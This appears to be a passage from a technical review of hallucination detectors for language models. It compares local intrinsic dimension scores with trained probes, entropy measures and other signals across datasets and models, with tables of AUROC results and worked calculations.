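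On truncated answers, probes averaged 0.858 on the base model and 0.875 on the tuned one, so tuning did not remove the information about truth from the last hidden state. Tuning could still have weakened the LID signal by changing the distances between the hidden states of different answers, which are all that LID uses. A tuned model learns when to end its reply, so its last hidden state may represent the decision to stop more than the content of the answer.

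Better models might also make a larger share of their errors confidently. If guesses have high LID because they depend on extra associations, as suggested earlier, confident errors would be harder for LID to detect. They would also be harder for semantic entropy to detect, but it scored 0.815 for Llama on TriviaQA, so many of the errors there still came with uncertainty.

None of these explanations accounts for the score of 0.490 on Mistral's truncated TriviaQA answers. Rambling is not the problem there, and the judge's labels were good enough for semantic entropy to score 0.760. Layer choice, neighbour settings and tuning could still be causes. The original result may also have depended on ROUGE-L or on something particular to Llama-2. Testing both label rules on Llama-2-7B and on the base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, with the original settings, would separate most of these possible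 causes.

### A related score on vision-language models

*Density Ridge Selective Prediction for LLM and VLM Hallucination Detection* (Shamsi, 2026) tested a different LID score as a baseline on models that answer questions about images. On A-OKVQA, whose questions about pictures require outside knowledge, the baseline scored 0.725 for Idefics3 and 0.470 for SmolVLM. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, it scored 0.511 for Idefics3.

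Shamsi tracks the final-layer hidden state across tokens as the model generates an answer, whereas the original method used one middle-layer state per answer. The method generates five answers to each question and combines their trajectories into one score. As in the original, a higher LID means lower confidence. Shamsi barely describes the LID calculation and does not specify where the neighbours come from. If they come from the same trajectories, the score is closer to the dimension of a cloud of token states than to the LID of a last-token state.

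Each test had only 60 questions, so the standard error near chance would be about 0.075 even in the most favourable case, where half the answers were wrong. The scores of 0.470 and 0.511 are therefore consistent with guessing. The 0.725 is probably not due to chance, but its true value could lie anywhere from the high 0.50s to the mid 0.80s. In the same test, the probability the model assigned to its own answer scored higher, at 0.795. This measure also scored 0.791 for SmolVLM on A-OKVQA, so those errors were detectable even though LID did not detect them.

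Shamsi also kept only questions that the model had answered correctly several times, which excluded those it nearly always got wrong. The main results cover seven pairings of model and dataset but give an LID score for only three. Given these limits and the different construction, the results are weak evidence for or against the original method.

### Other label-free scores on newer models

Other label-free scores have also done poorly on newer models. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) evaluated 22 detectors on six datasets. Two of these datasets, HaluBench and RAGTruth, consist of freely written answers without the correct answer in the prompt. On HaluBench, the label-free methods stayed near chance while two trained probes did well. On RAGTruth, where the model has to stay faithful to retrieved documents, all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57.

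Hussain and Kantarcioglu used twelve models but ran the full set of detectors on only one, Llama-3.3-70B, so their results don't show that label-free detection fails on newer models in general. After Wang and colleagues cut Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers to one sentence, EigenScore and semantic entropy both worked reasonably well on that model, but LID did not.

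## How the signal compares with trained probes and uncertainty measures

LID needs neither labelled answers nor repeated sampling, which is its main practical advantage over trained probes and most uncertainty measures. The table shows what each method requires.

| Method | Labelled answers | Answers per question | Model access | Reference set | Extra computation per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
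| LID-MLE | None | 1 | Hidden states | Yes, 2,000 answers in the original tests | One distance to each reference answer |
| LID-GeoMLE | None | 1 | Hidden states | Yes | The same search, repeated in every bootstrap copy |
| D-Score | Some, to choose settings | 1 | Hidden states of every token | No | The largest singular values of one matrix |
| EigenScore | None | 10 | Hidden states | No | Ten more answers and a small eigenvalue calculation |
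| Trained probe | Dozens to thousands | 1 | Hidden states | No | One run of a small classifier |
| Predictive entropy | None | 10 | Token probabilities | No | Ten more answers |
| Semantic entropy | None | 10 | Token probabilities | No | Ten more answers and up to 90 entailment checks |
| P(True) | None | 1 | Token probabilities | No | One more run of the model |

In Llama-2-7B, each hidden state has 4,096 numbers, so comparing one state with 2,000 others takes about 8 million multiplications. SAPLMA's small network takes about 1 million. Generating one token takes roughly 7 billion, so LID-MLE and the probe add almost no computation to an answer. Generating ten extra answers of ten tokens each takes about 700 billion.

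Hussain and Kantarcioglu timed a SAPLMA-style probe on the much larger Llama-3.3-70B at 111 milliseconds per answer once the hidden states were available. SelfCheckGPT, which samples ten answers and looks for contradictions between them, took about ten minutes of GPU time per question.

LID requires less computation than the entropy measures, but its only saving over a trained probe is that it needs no labels. Whether these savings are worthwhile depends on how much less accurate LID is.

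### Accuracy on the same answers

The best direct comparison comes from Wang and colleagues, who ran all these methods except D-Score and P(True) on the same five datasets. With answers cut after the first sentence, their probes averaged 0.875 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.869 on Mistral-7B-Instruct, compared with 0.584 and 0.563 for LID. The probes also beat the best of EigenScore and the entropy measures by 0.06 to 0.16 on every dataset with both models.

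Another baseline, lexical similarity, came closer to the probe. It averaged 0.819 on Llama and 0.739 on Mistral, and was only 0.017 behind the probe on Llama's TriviaQA answers. Wang and colleagues describe it as word overlap with the reference answer, which a detector in use would not have. But they also truncated the sampled answers for this baseline, so it may instead measure how much those answers agree with one another. If so, a simple count of shared words did better than semantic entropy on both models.

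These probe results are far above the 0.614 that SAPLMA averaged on Llama-2-7B in the original LID experiments. The choice of layer could explain much of the difference. Wang and colleagues trained probes at every layer and compared several rules for choosing one. On whole Llama answers, the best rule averaged 0.725 and the worst averaged 0.603, close to SAPLMA's score. On the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which is more like the models in the original experiments, the same two rules gave 0.790 and 0.632.

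Truncation raised the probes' average on Llama from 0.725 to 0.875. The original experiments did not use it, but it might have helped SAPLMA as well if Llama-2 often continued past its answer.

A shortage of labels is a less likely cause. SAPLMA had 3,000 training examples per dataset, compared with 9,000 for the newer probes, but Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that a similar probe came close to its best score on TruthfulQA with 250. The type of classifier may matter more when data are limited. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) tried several classifiers on the same hidden states from 1,750 multiple-choice questions. Logistic regression, which gives each number in the hidden state a single weight, scored 0.829, while a small neural network scored 0.783. SAPLMA is a neural network with three hidden layers, so it may have overfitted its training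 data.

The ROUGE-L labels could have raised or lowered SAPLMA's score. Mislabelled answers make it harder for a probe to learn what a wrong answer looks like, but a probe can also learn to predict length, which the ROUGE-L rule rewards. We can't separate these effects using the original comparison, but the later results show that SAPLMA's low score did not reflect a general limit of trained probes.

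### The dimension of the cloud and the direction of truth

A probe and LID can use the same hidden state and reach very different accuracy because they rely on different features of it. Suppose right answers lie on a flat sheet of paper and wrong answers lie on an identical sheet slightly above it. Every point has a local dimension of about two, so LID wouldn't differ between the sheets, but a probe could separate them perfectly by height. Statisticians call this a mean shift, where two groups have the same shape but different averages.

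*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a shift in the mean hidden state accounts for most of the separation between right and wrong answers. Cho and colleagues tested eleven models with between 124 million and 14 billion parameters on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The models read right and wrong answers supplied with the dataset rather than writing their own, and the researchers recorded the hidden state at the last token.

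Taken together, these states had a dimension of 8 to 12 at the layers where probes worked best, according to the same maximum-likelihood formula that LID uses. To find out how many directions distinguish right answers from wrong ones, Cho and colleagues used partial least squares, which finds the directions along which hidden states vary most closely with the labels. They then trained a probe on only the first few directions. The table gives the AUROC for four of the models.

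| Model | 1 direction | 3 directions | 8 directions | 32 directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.718 | 0.758 | 0.720 | 0.621 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.828 | 0.892 | 0.890 | 0.843 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.895 | 0.929 | 0.910 | 0.890 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.927 | 0.951 | 0.943 | 0.939 |

In all eleven models, probes were most accurate with two to eight directions, and a single direction gave most of that accuracy. Adding more directions lowered accuracy, presumably because the probe began to fit noise. The number of useful directions is therefore smaller than the dimension of the activation cloud, and the two can vary separately. Across models and layers, the dimension of the cloud explained only 18 per cent of the variation in probe accuracy.

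Within these few directions, a very simple rule works as well as a trained probe. Let $\mu_r$ be the average hidden state of the right answers and $\mu_w$ the average of the wrong ones. The rule accepts an answer $h$ if it lies closer to $\mu_r$. The difference between the squared distances is

$$\|h-\mu_w\|^2 - \|h-\mu_r\|^2 = 2(\mu_r-\mu_w)\cdot h + \|\mu_w\|^2 - \|\mu_r\|^2$$

The terms in $\|h\|^2$ cancel, so only the answer's position along the line between the two averages matters. In nine models, this rule scored within 0.02 of the probe. Without partial least squares, it still scored between 0.72 and 0.91 after Cho and colleagues put all the coordinates on a common scale.

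On Qwen2-7B, a method based on the two groups' averages had an AUROC of 0.913, and letting each group also have its own shape raised this only slightly, to 0.921. LID can benefit only from differences in shape or spacing, so this result suggests there is little left for it to detect. However, the comparison covers only eight directions chosen with labels, and the groups could differ more in the rest of the space.

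Cho and colleagues also tested LID directly on nine of the models. It scored between 0.511 and 0.578, while the two averages scored between 0.777 and 0.944. For each model, they chose whether to treat high or low LID as suspect after seeing which worked better, so these scores slightly overstate how well LID works.

The test differs from the original method in ways that could have lowered LID's score. It used 20 neighbours instead of 500. It also included right and wrong answers to the same questions, which probably lie close together and count as each other's neighbours. TruthfulQA targets common misconceptions, which LID might miss because they involve little guesswork. The result is good evidence that LID with a small neighbourhood misses such errors, but weaker evidence about hallucinations in general.

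On Qwen2-7B, LID scored 0.561, while averages estimated from 25 labelled answers scored 0.780 and those from 100 scored 0.869. Anyone who can check a few dozen answers would therefore have little reason to use LID on this kind of data.

The mean shift also seems to affect what a model writes. Cho and colleagues added a vector along the probe's direction to Qwen2-7B's hidden states while it answered new questions. The error rate ranged from 52 to 61 per cent, depending on the vector's sign and size. Vectors in random directions changed it by less than one percentage point. The grading was crude because it only compared the words in each answer with those in lists of right and wrong answers. But the same method had a similar effect in five other models.

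### When probes beat uncertainty measures

The advantage of probes over uncertainty measures depends on the questions. On TruthfulQA, semantic entropy scored between 0.55 and 0.60 in the four models for which Cho and colleagues report it, P(True) scored between 0.44 and 0.64, and probes scored between 0.80 and 0.94. This gap is expected for misconceptions, which a model repeats consistently and rates as true when asked.

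The gap almost disappeared on three more ordinary datasets. P(True) on Qwen2-7B scored 0.952 on science questions, 0.931 on fact-checking and 0.925 on common-sense questions, while the two-averages rule scored 0.967, 0.963 and 0.914, respectively. P(True) averaged only 0.540 on Llama-2-7B in the original LID experiments, so it was probably a much weaker baseline there than it would be on a newer model tuned to follow instructions.

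Testing on supplied answers makes all these scores higher than they would be in use. On multiple-choice common-sense questions, the two-averages rule scored 0.957 on supplied answers and 0.688 on answers that Qwen2-7B had chosen itself. Part of this drop may have occurred because the rule was trained on supplied answers and then tested on the model's own. The probes that Wang and colleagues trained and tested on a model's own answers averaged about 0.87.

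### Benchmarks that give away the answer

Supplied answers can also let a detector succeed without using any knowledge stored in the model. Hussain and Kantarcioglu examined this problem in *PARALLAX* with six question-and-answer datasets. Four (HaluEval, MedHallu, TruthfulQA and a set of legal questions) put ready-made right and wrong answers in the prompt. The other two, HaluBench and RAGTruth, use freely written answers.

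A control score compares only the words of an answer with those of the reference, without using the language model. It reached 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on the legal questions, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. A hidden-state method that scores 0.95 on HaluEval might therefore be detecting differences in wording.

The control needs the reference answer, so its high score doesn't prove that other methods use the same shortcut. The paper's own probe, DRIFT, is a classifier trained on the differences between hidden states at four upper layers. In a rerun on HaluEval, it scored 0.96 with the supplied answers and 0.62 when the model wrote its own, which is more direct evidence of the shortcut.

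They ran all 22 methods on Llama-3.3-70B. The table shows a selection.

| Method | Labels | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRIFT | Yes | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| SAPLMA | Yes | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| Activation variance | Yes | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| HaloScope | No | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| EigenScore | No | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
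| P(True) | No | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| SelfCheckGPT | No | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Words only | Reference answer | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |

On HaluBench, the two probes, DRIFT and SAPLMA, did much better than any method that doesn't use labels. This held across twelve models from six families, with both probes averaging 0.879 and SelfCheckGPT averaging 0.557. On TruthfulQA, DRIFT averaged 0.669 and SAPLMA averaged 0.706.

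Some of Hussain and Kantarcioglu's conclusions go further than their results support. They describe label-free methods as near chance on HaluBench, but two of these methods, HaloScope and MIND, scored 0.67, which is too high to be luck with 500 answers. They also report the words-only control's score on HaluBench as about 0.50 in one place and 0.77 in their results table. If 0.77 is right, wording could account for part of the probes' success there too.

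The RAGTruth results need a similar correction, because the reported range of 0.43 to 0.57 leaves out activation variance, which scored 0.78 in the table. This method samples ten answers and trains a probe on how much each number in the hidden state varies between them. The 0.78 would mean that internal signals can detect errors on RAGTruth, but it is hard to trust without a better explanation of why the same method scored 0.27 on TruthfulQA, far below chance. The paper's explanation is that confident myths have low variance, but a probe trained on TruthfulQA labels should have learned that pattern.

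LID was not among the 22 methods. EigenScore is a related measure, but we can infer little about LID from its score of 0.50. EigenScore depends on fresh samples from the model, so a right and a wrong supplied answer to the same question get nearly the same score. LID is computed from the supplied answer itself and could in principle distinguish them. HaloScope is more similar to LID, because it measures how poorly an answer's hidden state fits the main directions of a set of other answers. It scored 0.51 and 0.67 on the two sets of freely written answers, which suggests that comparing an answer with unlabelled answers gives a modest signal at best.

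### What hidden states add to the output

A detector that scores well on its own can still be of little use if the model's output already provides the same information. Li and colleagues measured how much the two overlap on two cybersecurity tasks, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In one task, the model read a description of an attack technique or software weakness and had to give its catalogue number. An answer counted as wrong if it contained a number that did not exist. The other task used multiple-choice questions.

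They first trained separate classifiers on five kinds of information: the answer chosen, its length and format, its full text, the prompt, and a group of confidence signals that included token probabilities and agreement between samples. Another classifier combined the five scores. They then added a sixth score, from a probe on the hidden state at 70 per cent of the model's depth, and measured the gain:

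$$\Delta_H = \text{AUROC}(\text{output and hidden state}) - \text{AUROC}(\text{output})$$

| Model and task | Output | Hidden state | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, catalogue numbers | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Llama, catalogue numbers | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 | 0.028 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

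The hidden state was most accurate on its own in the catalogue task, but it added least to the output there. The output was nearly sufficient by itself because the models often invented the same numbers repeatedly. A classifier given only the numbers scored 0.983 on Qwen. When the hidden states were instead read from a separate statement for each catalogue number, the gain from adding them rose to 0.004 on Qwen.

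The gains in the catalogue task are small partly because there was little room for improvement. In all four rows, the gain is 14 to 17 per cent of the distance between the output score and a perfect 1. Hidden states therefore seem to add a moderate amount of information in both tasks.

Hidden states appear to add more when the baseline is weaker. When Li and colleagues removed the confidence signals from the baseline, hidden states added more, but the combined detector became less accurate. For Llama on multiple-choice questions, the gain was 0.060 when the baseline included only the text of the chosen option and 0.039 when it also included Llama's full response. The original LID experiments compared LID with uncertainty measures one at a time, so they don't measure how much LID would add to a good combination of those measures.

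### D-Score as a label-free alternative

Like LID, D-Score uses hidden states from a single answer and doesn't require training a classifier. It needs no reference set, but the text must have enough tokens to form a useful matrix of token states, so LID is better suited to answers of a few words.

The reasoning is also similar. Raimondi and colleagues suggest that when a model processes a claim that conflicts with its stored knowledge, the hidden states contain both the claim and traces of the conflicting information. Those traces raise the count if they are strong enough and lie in new directions. In the earlier example, where three singular values met the threshold of 10, adding a perpendicular component with singular values of 20 and 15 would raise the score from 3 to 5. In real conflicts, the traces may not be perpendicular to everything else, so this possible mechanism still needs evidence.

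Raimondi and colleagues tested D-Score on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-7B. Its AUROC was 0.629, 0.670 and 0.639, respectively, on FAVA, a collection of longer texts in which people marked factual errors. On summaries from RAGTruth, it was 0.573, 0.615 and 0.602. In all six comparisons, its AUROC was higher than that of Hidden Score, an earlier measure based on the average logarithm of the singular values, by 0.03 to 0.10.

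These scores are modest, and they come from the best layer for each model, which a user could not identify without labels. Text length may also explain part of the signal, because the count cannot exceed the number of tokens and a longer text has more chances to contain an error. Raimondi and colleagues acknowledge that length may affect the score but do not report how well length alone would perform. Their comparison with simple uncertainty measures is also doubtful. On FAVA, the AUROCs for perplexity and two entropy measures are the same for Llama-2-7B as for Llama-3-8B, which is very unlikely if they were computed separately for each model.

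They also checked whether D-Score works better on errors that the model can recognise. They asked each model whether the text contained a hallucination and kept only the false texts that it flagged. On Llama-3-8B, the AUROC rose from 0.670 to 0.725, as the conflict explanation predicts. But only 118 texts remained, so the rise could be due to chance, and the AUROC did not rise on Llama-2-7B. A detector is also least needed for these errors, because asking the model already catches them.

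None of these studies compares D-Score with LID on the same texts, but Hidden Score allows an indirect comparison on TruthfulQA. Cho and colleagues found that Hidden Score reached only 0.53 on GPT-2-Large at the best of eight layers. LID scored 0.511 on the same model. Both label-free measures were close to chance on misconceptions, while the two labelled averages scored 0.79.

### Combining LID with other signals

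A weak detector can still be useful if it catches errors that others miss. LID might catch errors that semantic entropy misses when a model repeats the same wrong answer. None of these studies combines LID with another signal, so there is no direct evidence on whether combining them helps.

A rough calculation gives an idea of the possible gain. Suppose two scores follow bell curves of equal width for right and wrong answers, and are independent within each group. If $z$ is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to an AUROC on the normal curve, the best combination of the two has

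$$z = \sqrt{z_1^2 + z_2^2}$$

On truncated Llama-3.1 answers, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.749 and LID had 0.584. These correspond to $z$ values of 0.67 and 0.21, which combine to 0.70, or an AUROC of about 0.76. LID would add about 0.01 to semantic entropy and, by the same calculation, about 0.004 to a probe that scores 0.875. With the original Llama-2-7B averages of 0.746 for LID and 0.694 for semantic entropy, the combination would reach about 0.80, a gain of 0.05 over LID alone. The gains would probably be smaller if both scores often rise on the same answers.

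Combining detectors does not always help. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used a trained classifier to combine four of their methods. The combination scored 0.698 on TruthfulQA, while DRIFT alone scored 0.729. On HaluBench it scored 0.956, while one of its four components alone scored 0.966. Li and colleagues' method would test LID better. Adding LID to their combined output score, and then to that score and the probe together, would show whether LID contains information that the other signals lack.

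## Whether the signal transfers across models, tasks and question domains

A detector that works on trivia questions with one model may fail on medical questions, on summaries or on the next version of the model. In tests on Llama-2, LID ranked answers by correctness almost as well when the neighbouring activations used to estimate it came from a different dataset as when they came from the same one. A LID cut-off transfers much less well, because the typical LID can differ more between two datasets than between right and wrong answers within either one.

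*Beyond In-Domain Detection* (2026) defines the general problem as training a detector on labelled answers from one domain and testing it on several others. LID needs no labelled training data, but anyone who moves it to a new setting still relies on four things from the old one:

- the direction of the effect, meaning the assumption that wrong answers have higher LID
- the reference set, if there are no stored answers from the new setting
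- the layer, or the rule for choosing it
- the cut-off above which an answer counts as suspect

AUROC tests the direction, the reference set and the layer, but not the cut-off.

### Neighbours from another dataset

Yin and colleagues tested the reference set by scoring answers from each of their four datasets against neighbours from each of the other three. The table gives the AUROC for each pairing.

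| Answers tested | TriviaQA neighbours | HotpotQA neighbours | TydiQA neighbours | CoQA neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.748 | 0.724 | 0.765 | 0.747 |
| HotpotQA | 0.729 | 0.747 | 0.744 | 0.753 |
| TydiQA | 0.734 | 0.726 | 0.745 | 0.751 |
| CoQA | 0.745 | 0.724 | 0.736 | 0.763 |

When the answers and their neighbours come from the same dataset, the scores equal those of LID-MLE on Llama-2-13B in the main experiments, so the test evidently used that model and the plain estimate. The score averages 0.751 with neighbours from the same dataset and 0.740 with neighbours from another. The largest drop is 0.039, for CoQA answers with HotpotQA neighbours. The score rose in three pairings, by 0.017 for TriviaQA answers with TydiQA neighbours and by 0.006 each for HotpotQA and TydiQA answers with CoQA neighbours.

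Yin and colleagues suggest that a reference set helps when the model answers more of its questions correctly. They give the example of TydiQA neighbours improving detection on HotpotQA, but their table shows a slight fall, from 0.747 to 0.744. The largest rise came from using TydiQA neighbours on TriviaQA, which doesn't fit the suggestion either, since the model answered 50 per cent of TydiQA questions correctly and 72 per cent of TriviaQA questions. Detection improved in only two of the six pairings where the neighbours came from the dataset with higher accuracy, and in one of the other six.

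The small losses fit the earlier suspicion that LID with 500 neighbours measures an answer's position relative to a broad set of answers. TriviaQA answers come from the model's memory, while CoQA answers come from passages on other topics, so the two are unlikely to share a small patch of the manifold. If the detector depended on such a patch, replacing every neighbour should have reduced its performance more.

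The test covers only a modest change of setting, because all the reference answers were short, in English and from the same model. Each AUROC depends only on how LID ranks answers within a single dataset, so changing the neighbours could have added 5 to every LID without affecting any score in the table.

### One cut-off for two datasets

An LID cut-off that works on one dataset can fail on another, even when the AUROC is perfect on both. Suppose two right answers on TriviaQA have LIDs of 9 and 10, and two wrong ones have 12 and 13. On CoQA, the right answers have 14 and 15 and the wrong ones 16 and 17. The AUROC is 1 on each dataset. But a cut-off of 11, which separates right from wrong answers on TriviaQA, flags every CoQA answer, and a cut-off of 15.5, which separates them on CoQA, flags nothing on TriviaQA.

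Pooling the eight answers makes the problem visible. If two datasets have the same number of answers and half of each are wrong, the pooled AUROC is an average over four kinds of pair:

$$A_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{1}{4}\left(A_{TT} + A_{CC} + A_{CT} + A_{TC}\right)$$

The first letter of each subscript gives the dataset of the wrong answer, and the second gives the dataset of the right one. In the example, $A_{TC}$ is 0 because both wrong TriviaQA answers score below both right CoQA answers. The other three terms are 1, so the pooled AUROC is 0.75.

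The local intrinsic dimensions (LIDs) of right and wrong answers overlap, and their ranges differ between datasets. When Yin and colleagues measured LID-MLE on 1,000 samples, it averaged 9.4 for right answers and 12.4 for wrong ones on TriviaQA, and 14.5 and 16.6 on CoQA. We can estimate how well a cut-off transfers by assuming normal distributions with the spreads implied by the AUROCs for Llama-2-7B. A cut-off of 10.9, halfway between the TriviaQA averages, would flag about 95 per cent of the right answers on CoQA as wrong. The halfway point for CoQA, 15.6, would miss about 84 per cent of the wrong answers on TriviaQA. A cut-off of 13, between the two, would still flag about three-quarters of the right CoQA answers and miss more than half of the wrong TriviaQA ones.

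One remedy is to replace each LID with its rank among unlabelled answers to the same kind of question. This requires knowing what kind of question the user asked, and it discards differences in error rate between kinds of question. Llama-2-7B got 34 per cent of TriviaQA questions wrong and 74 per cent of HotpotQA questions. Flagging the top 34 per cent of answers on both would miss more than half of the errors on HotpotQA, even if the ranking were perfect.

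Pooling domains can also make a detector look better than it is, if the domain with higher scores has more errors. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from RAGTruth, a dataset that combines question answering, summarisation and data-to-text (describing structured data). Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 86 per cent of its data-to-text responses, 52 per cent of its answers to questions and 46 per cent of its summaries.

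ReDeEP is a detector that compares how much the model draws on the supplied text with how much it draws on stored knowledge. In one test, its AUROC was 0.395 on data-to-text, 0.636 on question answering and 0.577 on summaries, but 0.732 on all three together. A rule that flagged every data-to-text response scored 0.712. A pooled score is therefore hard to interpret without the scores for each domain.

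### Related scores on maths, history and counting

Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, ran a more controlled test of domain shift. They didn't test LID, but two of their three scores also describe how hidden states spread. Both use the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the matrix of dot products between the states of a text's $N$ tokens. Hidden Score is their average logarithm, and matrix entropy measures how evenly they share the total:

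$$HS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log \lambda_i \qquad ME = -\sum_i q_i \log q_i, \quad q_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

The third, attention score, uses attention weights, which set how much each token draws on itself and on earlier tokens. It averages the logarithm of each token's weight on itself.

Each question asked for the product of two numbers, the year of a historical event or how often a word appeared in a list. Yeats and colleagues wrote the responses from a template, such as "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438", and made wrong versions by changing the number. They then ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on these responses and recorded its internal states. The table gives AUROCs for the largest errors, which were off by 100 to 999 in maths, 21 to 50 years in history and 3 in counting.

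| Questions | Hidden Score | Matrix entropy | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| History | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Counting | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| All three | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

Hidden Score's performance fell from 0.92 on maths to 0.57 on the pooled questions. Some of that fall comes from counting, where it barely worked. But its average performance on the three domains tested separately is 0.71, so differences between the domains account for much of the rest. Yeats and colleagues found that the typical Hidden Score value varied more between domains than between right and wrong answers.

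Hidden Score's sensitivity to scale can't fully explain the loss. Doubling every hidden state adds $\log 4$ to Hidden Score but leaves matrix entropy unchanged, and matrix entropy did just as badly on the pooled questions. LID doesn't depend on scale either, yet its range differs between TriviaQA and CoQA.

The best layer also changed with the domain. For maths, it was layer 30 or 31, near the end of the model, with all three scores. For the largest errors, it was layer 16 in history and ranged from 14 to 30 in counting. Yeats and colleagues used the labels to pick the best layer for each table entry, so a user who had to choose one layer in advance would get worse results. LID's rule for choosing a layer needs no labels, but Wang and colleagues found that it often missed the best layer by a wide margin on newer models.

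### Comparing an answer with altered copies of itself

To reduce the effect of domain, Yeats and colleagues compared each response with altered copies of the same response. For an answer of 2438, the copies contained 2433, 2436, 2437, 2439, 2440 and 2443. They computed the score $f$ for the original state matrix $H$ and for the $k$ copies $H^1, \dots, H^k$, and normalised it:

$$f^*(H) = \frac{f(H)-\mu}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(f(H^i)-\mu\right)^2}}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f(H^i)$$

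For example, a maths response might have a Hidden Score of 5.0, while its copies average 5.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2. A history response might score 8.0, while its copies average 8.6 with the same standard deviation. Both normalised scores are −3, even though the original scores are in different ranges. Because the copies are all wrong, a right answer should score below its copies, and a wrong answer should score about the same as them.

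On the smallest errors, with the three domains pooled, normalisation raised Hidden Score and matrix entropy by about 40 points to 0.96, and attention score by about 34 points to 0.89. All three results exceed 0.88, the highest that any score had reached on a single domain at that error size. Normalisation must therefore also remove variation between questions within a domain.

The gains might not carry over to errors that a model makes itself. In this test, the researchers supplied the wrong numbers, and the model would often have assigned a higher probability to a different number. When a model confidently generates a wrong answer, it may have assigned that answer the highest probability. Altered copies of the wrong answer would then look unusual by comparison, just as altered copies of a right answer do.

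Applying the method to ordinary text is also difficult. Someone has to find the words that contain the answer, and Yeats and colleagues suggest using another language model for this. Those words then need suitable replacements. It is easy to add 2 to a number, but less clear which names should replace "John Cusack" in an answer about the Flint films, and one of them might be the correct answer, "James Coburn". A biography contains many claims, and each would need its own set of copies and extra runs of the model.

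A user could normalise LID in the same way, by computing the LID of each copy's last token against the same reference set and subtracting the average. This should remove much of the difference between TriviaQA and CoQA. Yeats and colleagues cite LID as a related method but didn't try this.

### Whether wrong answers always have the higher value

Yeats and colleagues also created responses with other faults, and the direction of the effect sometimes reversed. To simulate incoherence, they repeated a response up to four times with conflicting numbers, ending with the right one. On the most repetitive versions, Hidden Score had a pooled AUROC of 0.03, meaning that incoherent responses nearly always scored as less suspect than correct ones, while matrix entropy had an AUROC of 1.00. When they cut responses off after 70 per cent of their length, the AUROC was 0.83 for Hidden Score and 0.39 for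 matrix entropy.

Repetition and length probably explain these reversals. Repeated words have similar hidden states, which makes many eigenvalues small and lowers Hidden Score. A longer text has more eigenvalues, which raises the maximum possible matrix entropy. LID could show similar reversals if a new task changed the form of wrong answers, but it uses one state per answer, so length wouldn't affect it in the same way.

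The evidence is mixed on whether wrong answers consistently have higher LID than correct ones. They did on all four datasets with both Llama-2 models, but with Llama-3.1 and Mistral, LID was close to chance at telling the two apart on most datasets. Cho and colleagues chose separately for each model whether high or low LID would indicate a wrong answer, so their tests can't show whether the direction is consistent across models.

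There is better evidence that wrong answers spread more widely as a group. In *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition*, Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026) sampled ten answers to each TydiQA question from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They summarised each answer at each layer by the highest value each hidden-state coordinate reached. They computed the effective rank of these summaries by applying the RankMe formula to the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix. In the middle layers, wrong answers had 2.0 to 2.2 times the effective rank of an equal number of right ones. The ratio was still 1.5 to 1.6 when they paired each wrong answer with a right answer to the same question.

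This agrees with the TwoNN results on Llama-2, where wrong answers also had a higher dimension as a group. LID may still be unable to identify individual wrong answers, because a group of answers can spread in many directions while the distances from each member to its neighbours are similar to those of a right answer.

### Average dimension and model quality

A lower LID suggests a better answer within one model, but average LID may not show which of two models is more accurate. As described earlier, LID tended to rise along with accuracy when Yin and colleagues tuned Llama-2-7B to follow instructions.

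For example, suppose right answers have an LID of 9 and wrong ones 12, and half the answers are right, so the average LID is 10.5. After tuning, right answers have an LID of 12 and wrong ones 15, and 70 per cent of the answers are right. The average has risen to 12.9, although right answers still have lower LID than wrong ones.

*Less is More* reports the reverse relation between average dimension and performance, mostly in small models. It averages local TwoNN estimates over tokens sampled from a dataset. When the researchers trained BERT to recognise emotions in dialogue, the average fell from 9.9 to about 7.25 in the first pass through the data. It then rose to about 8 as the model began to overfit, fitting the training examples at the expense of new ones. In another experiment, they trained a tiny model to add numbers modulo 197. The average dropped at about the time the model began to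 solve sums outside its training set, and stayed mostly flat in runs where the model only memorised examples.

One likely reason the two studies disagree is that *Less is More* samples tokens from anywhere in a text, while Yin and colleagues use the last token of each answer. Another is the choice of test data. When *Less is More* tuned RoBERTa on a set of dialogues, the average dimension of similar dialogues fell by 1.19 standard deviations, but that of Wikipedia and Reddit text hardly changed. When it tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia, the dimension of the dialogues and Reddit text rose. Yin and colleagues tuned on many varied tasks and measured LID on separate question sets, where a rise would fit the GPT-2 result.

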